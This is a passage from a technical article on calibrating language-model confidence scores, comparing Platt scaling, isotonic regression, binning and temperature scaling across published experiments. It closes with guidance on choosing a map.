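| Qwen3-4B, GSMHard | 0.077 | 0.131 | 0.217 | 0.210 | 0.210 |

For Qwen3-4B, neither map beats the constant prediction. Its answer-token probabilities are nearly all close to 1, so they contain almost no useful information.

Isotonic regression can also make calibration worse. Across six kinds of raw score, it raised the ECE in 8 of 90 cases, and in all eight the raw ECE was 0.055 or lower. The largest rise, from 0.055 to 0.076, was for Llama-3.2-3B's probability of "True" on GSM8K. Platt scaling lowered the same score's ECE to 0.044.

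Overfitting is an unlikely cause of that rise, because the map had 7,473 labels. The same model's four token-probability scores also had ECEs of 0.074 or 0.075 after isotonic regression, up to which point they had ranged from 0.092 to 0.218. These similar results suggest that the calibration and test questions differed. The calibration answers came from GSM8K's public training questions, which the model may have seen during its own training. If its accuracy was about seven percentage points higher on those questions than on the test questions, isotonic regression would make every score too high by about that much.

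### Isotonic regression, binning and Platt scaling compared

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* found that Platt scaling did slightly better than temperature scaling. It also tested histogram binning and isotonic regression on the same scores. Five open models answered questions from MMLU, SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). Each confidence was a distribution of values, and the maps corrected its mean. The semantic score measures how many of 20 sampled answers agree in meaning. The errors below are averages over all models and datasets.

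| Map | ECE, confidence in words | ECE, token probability | ECE, semantic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.280 | 0.262 | 0.267 |
| Platt scaling | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.060 |
| Histogram binning | 0.110 | 0.090 | 0.060 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.114 | 0.090 | 0.065 |

Platt scaling's ECE is at most 0.005 lower than that of either non-parametric map, while each map's ECE varies across models and datasets with a standard deviation of 0.014 to 0.039. These figures don't establish a difference in ECE, although the paper calls Platt scaling the consistent winner.

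The maps differ more clearly on the paper's second measure, *Faithfulness Divergence*. It measures how much a reader's belief would have to change on learning whether the answer was right, with a larger penalty for firmly held beliefs. For token probabilities, it was 0.50 after Platt scaling, 0.51 after histogram binning and 1.65 after isotonic regression. The paper attributes the isotonic result to the method's instability on small calibration sets. Confidences of exactly 0 or 1 probably contributed, because this measure, like the log loss, penalises a wrong answer at an extreme confidence very heavily. Clipping or smoothing the isotonic map might have removed much of the gap.

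The experiment may also have favoured simple maps. For its main tests, the paper fitted the maps on the first 30% of each dataset, not a random 30%. If a dataset lists its questions by subject, the first 30% covers different subjects from the rest, and a flexible map will fit details that don't hold for the remaining questions.

### When isotonic regression overtakes a curve

The older advice comes from *Predicting good probabilities with supervised learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005), which compared Platt scaling and isotonic regression on ordinary classifiers. Platt scaling did better with small calibration sets, up to somewhere between 200 and 1,000 cases. With 1,000 or more, isotonic regression did as well or better.

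A rough calculation gives similar numbers. Take the earlier example of a model whose accuracy rises evenly from 40% to 95%. The standard large-sample formula puts the mean squared error of isotonic regression at about

$$0.26\left(\frac{4vr}{n}\right)^{2/3},$$

where $v = 0.19$ is the average variance of a label, $r = 0.55$ is the rise in accuracy and $n$ is the number of labels. With 1,000 labels this is 0.0015. For Platt scaling, the earlier estimate of $2v/n$ gives 0.0004, and a wrong shape adds the square of the curve's typical error. Setting the two totals equal gives the point at which isotonic regression becomes more accurate.

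| Typical error from the curve's wrong shape | Labels at which isotonic regression overtakes Platt scaling |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 180 |
| 0.03 | about 1,400 |
| 0.02 | about 5,600 |
| 0 | never |

The formula leaves out isotonic regression's extra error at both ends of the range, so the true crossing points come somewhat later. Using a threshold of 1,000 labels therefore amounts to assuming the curve is off by three or four percentage points. That is a reasonable guess for an unfamiliar score, but a team with 1,000 labels can hold some back to compare the two maps directly.

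### Why fifty labels can be enough

Ma and colleagues also varied the number of labels used to calibrate Llama-3.1-8B's answer-token probability. Fifty labels were enough to lower the ECE substantially on all three datasets. The improvement became stable with fewer labels on GSMHard than on GSM8K or SVAMP.

In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern for stated confidences. They fitted isotonic regression to answers from GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Before calibration, the ECE was 0.642.

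| Calibration labels | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE on 1,000 test answers | 0.239 | 0.137 | 0.063 | 0.093 | 0.067 | 0.060 | 0.060 |

The rise in error between 50 and 100 labels is probably chance, and the error hardly changes after 250 labels. An error of 0.060 is rather high for a map fitted to 1,000 labels, so the calibration and test questions may have differed in difficulty here too.

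Most of the raw error in these experiments is the gap between average confidence and accuracy. Estimating that gap takes far fewer labels than keeping five bins within 0.1 of the truth, which requires over 1,000 according to the theory in an earlier section, so these results are compatible with that theory. On GSMHard, Llama-3.1-8B was right 35% of the time with an average confidence of about 0.97. With fifty labels, an accuracy of 35% can be estimated with a typical error of 0.05, so replacing every score with the estimated accuracy would cut the ECE from 0.62 to roughly 0.05.

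The cautious bound allows for this. With 50 labels in one bin, it guarantees with 90% probability that the error is at most 0.17, a large improvement on 0.62. With the same 50 labels split across five bins, that limit rises to 0.51. The learning curves measure how quickly a map removes the average error, while the five-bin guarantee covers every confidence value at once and needs far more labels.

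Harder questions need fewer labels partly because the raw error is larger, so even a rough estimate helps. Ma and colleagues give the other reason, which is that a small sample of easy questions contains few mistakes. Fifty answers from Llama-3.1-8B include about 33 wrong ones on GSMHard but only nine on GSM8K. Qwen3-8B gets 95.8% of GSM8K right, so 50 of its answers include about two mistakes, and 12% of such samples include none. When a sample has no mistakes, isotonic regression returns a confidence of 1 for every answer.

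Ma and colleagues suggest sampling more wrong answers when labels are limited. This doesn't reduce the labelling, because nobody knows which answers are wrong before labelling them. It also biases the map unless each answer is weighted to compensate. In a bin with 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, counting every wrong answer twice lowers the share correct from 0.90 to 0.82. Labelling more answers in a chosen range of raw scores is safer, because the choice doesn't depend on the labels.

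### A low ECE from a weak score

Wu and colleagues also measured whether the corrected confidences help someone decide when to use an answer. In their model, a user accepts an answer if its confidence $s$ is at least some threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs $t/(1-t)$, and declining to answer earns 0. A cautious user has a high threshold because mistakes are expensive. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives the score for one answer:

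$$\begin{cases} s & \text{if the answer is right,}\\ s+\ln(1-s) & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.95 scores −2.05. If the true chance of being right is $p$, the expected score is highest when $s = p$.

On SimpleQA, isotonic regression greatly raised this decision score, but only to about zero. The last column below gives $a+(1-a)\ln(1-a)$, the expected score when every answer gets the same confidence, equal to the model's accuracy $a$.

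| Model | Accuracy | ECE before and after | Decision score before | After isotonic regression | Constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 19.4% | 0.681, 0.015 | −2.97 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 19.6% | 0.607, 0.017 | −0.88 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 12.0% | 0.642, 0.060 | −0.66 | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.9% | 0.886, 0.036 | −3.86 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Phi-4 | 8.5% | 0.841, 0.018 | −3.63 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

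The constant does about as well as the fitted map for every model. A system that never answered would score 0, and Llama-3.3-70B could reach 0.194 if its confidences separated right from wrong answers perfectly. The map stopped the model from being dangerously overconfident, but it left users with almost no way to tell which answers to accept.

In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked three models to estimate, before answering each question, how likely they were to get it right. The target was the share of correct answers among 100 sampled responses to the question, so a perfect prediction has a Brier score of 0. Across seven datasets and two kinds of raw score, isotonic regression lowered the Brier score in 41 of 42 cases. The exception was gpt-oss-20b's stated confidence on MATH-500, where the Brier score rose from an already low 0.019 to 0.022.

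Some of the largest gains again came from correcting an average error in confidence. On SimpleQA, the Brier score of Qwen3-8B's stated confidence fell from 0.467 to 0.027. The model's average accuracy on that dataset was 3.1%, so always predicting 3.1% would score at most 0.031 × 0.969 = 0.030.

The choice of raw score often mattered as much as the correction. On AIME, a set of competition maths problems, isotonic regression lowered Qwen3-8B's Brier score from 0.409 to 0.133 for stated confidence and from 0.473 to 0.090 for the probability of answering "Yes". Yang and colleagues also trained a linear *probe* to predict success from the model's internal activations, which scored 0.058. For gpt-oss-20b, the corrected stated confidence did better than the probe, scoring 0.055 against 0.097. It therefore makes sense to try several raw scores on the same labels before comparing maps.

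### Moving a map to other questions or another model

The earlier examples of moving a map between GSM8K and GSMHard come from a larger set of tests by Ma and colleagues, who also moved maps between models and tried temperature scaling. The table gives the change in ECE from the uncorrected answer-token probabilities, so a negative number is an improvement.

| Fitted on | Applied to | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling |
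|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | −0.209 | −0.083 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | +0.189 | +0.213 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | Qwen3-4B, GSMHard | −0.034 | −0.054 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSMHard | Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | +0.242 | −0.011 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | −0.003 | −0.002 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | +0.458 | +0.658 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | Qwen3-4B, GSMHard | −0.185 | −0.003 |
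| Qwen3-4B, GSMHard | Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | −0.527 | −0.318 |

A map fitted on GSM8K transfers to GSMHard better than the reverse because it lowers confidence less. For Llama-3.1-8B, the map fitted on GSMHard lowers a confidence of 0.97 to 0.35, which is closer to the true accuracy only if that accuracy is below the midpoint, 0.66. The model's accuracy on GSM8K is 0.82, so the map moves its confidence further from the truth there. The map fitted on GSM8K lowers the confidence to about 0.82, which is an improvement for any accuracy below about 0.9. On harder questions it corrects too little, but it still helps.

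Maps fail for different reasons when they are moved between models. When Ma and colleagues applied Qwen3-4B's GSM8K maps to Llama-3.1-8B, isotonic regression raised the ECE from 0.166 to 0.624. The largest error in any bin was also 0.624 and the accuracy was 0.824, so the map must have given nearly every answer a confidence of about 0.20. Almost all of Qwen's scores are very close to 1, so its rare lower scores probably belong to unusual and mostly wrong answers. Llama's ordinary scores would then fall in the range to which Qwen's map assigns low confidence.

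Temperature scaling did even worse, with an ECE of 0.824, which means that nearly every confidence was close to 0. The temperature fitted to Qwen was 3.90, while the one fitted to Llama was 1.82. Ma and colleagues applied the temperature to the model's logits, where a temperature that is too high spreads the probability over the whole vocabulary and leaves very little for the token the model chose. So a one-parameter map is no safer to reuse on another model than a flexible one.

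*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* had more success moving Platt maps between datasets for the same model. It measured the ECE after a language model rewrote each answer to express the corrected confidence in words. With token probabilities as the raw score, a map fitted on SQuAD 2.0 reduced the ECE on TruthfulQA by 61%, while a map fitted on TruthfulQA itself reduced it by 42%. The models were overconfident on every dataset, so each map at least moved the confidences in the right direction.

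The size of the overconfidence also affected how well a map transferred. When the raw score was the confidence expressed in words, the average overconfidence was 0.05 on MMLU and 0.36 on TruthfulQA. A map fitted on MMLU reduced the ECE on TruthfulQA by only 12%, while one fitted on TruthfulQA reduced it by 40%. Comparing average confidence with accuracy on a small labelled sample of the new questions is therefore a useful first check before reusing a map.

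Changing the sampling temperature is a milder shift. Yang and colleagues halved and quartered the temperature for three models on three datasets, and average accuracy changed by at most 1.2 percentage points.

Shift can also go undetected within a single dataset if the test set shares too much with the calibration set. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to describe another model's internal activations in words. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four of them on models that had learned to conceal one of 20 secret words. Each oracle gave 6,000 answers per confidence method, 300 for each word. Asking an oracle to write its confidence as a number gave no useful signal for any of the four.

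A random split of such data would make even that useless number look well calibrated. Suppose half the answers are right overall, and two answers about the same word have a correlation of 0.5. A random split puts answers about every word in both halves, so the halves have nearly the same accuracy, and a map that gave every answer the calibration half's accuracy would be off by only about 0.01 on the test half. If the data are instead split by word, with ten words in each half, the typical error is about 0.13. The split by word is the relevant test because an auditor will meet words that are not in the calibration set. By the formula for clustered samples, the 6,000 answers carry about as much information as 40 independent ones.

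Torrielli and colleagues had better results with scores that do contain a signal. For free-text answers, the best calibrated confidence was the share of 20 sampled answers that agreed, and tuning the sampling temperature took only five labelled words. With more labels, a rescaled probability of the answer was about as well calibrated and needed one generation instead of 20.

### Choosing a map

The first consideration is whether a guarantee is needed, because that rules out most maps. The second is whether the labelled answers resemble the ones the map will be applied to, since no map is safe if they don't. The number of labels and the shape of the error matter only after these. If two maps remain, the one with the lower Brier score on held-out answers is the natural choice, and Platt scaling is a good default when the difference is within the noise.

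| Consideration | Situation | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|
| Number of labels | under 50 | the overall accuracy as the confidence for every answer |
| | 50 to about 1,000 | Platt scaling |
| | more than about 1,000 | isotonic regression with smoothed ends, if it beats Platt scaling on held-out answers |
| Shape of the error | confidence too high or too extreme throughout | Platt scaling |
| | accuracy rises with the score, but not along a sigmoid | isotonic regression |
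| | accuracy really falls somewhere as the score rises | histogram binning, with hundreds of labels per bin |
| Tied scores | a few stated values, each with hundreds of labels | one bin per value |
| | a few stated values with few labels | Platt scaling, or bins that merge neighbouring values |
| Need for ranking | raw scores mostly distinct | any map for the confidence, and the raw score for the order |
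| | raw scores tied or with an AUROC near 0.5 | a different raw score |
| Need for a guarantee | a stated maximum error for every confidence | equal-mass binning with about five bins and at least 1,000 independent labels |
| Expected shift | new model or new version | new labels and a new map |
| | harder questions, same model | the old map for now, which probably corrects too little |
| | easier questions, same model | no map until a new labelled sample shows how much correction is needed |
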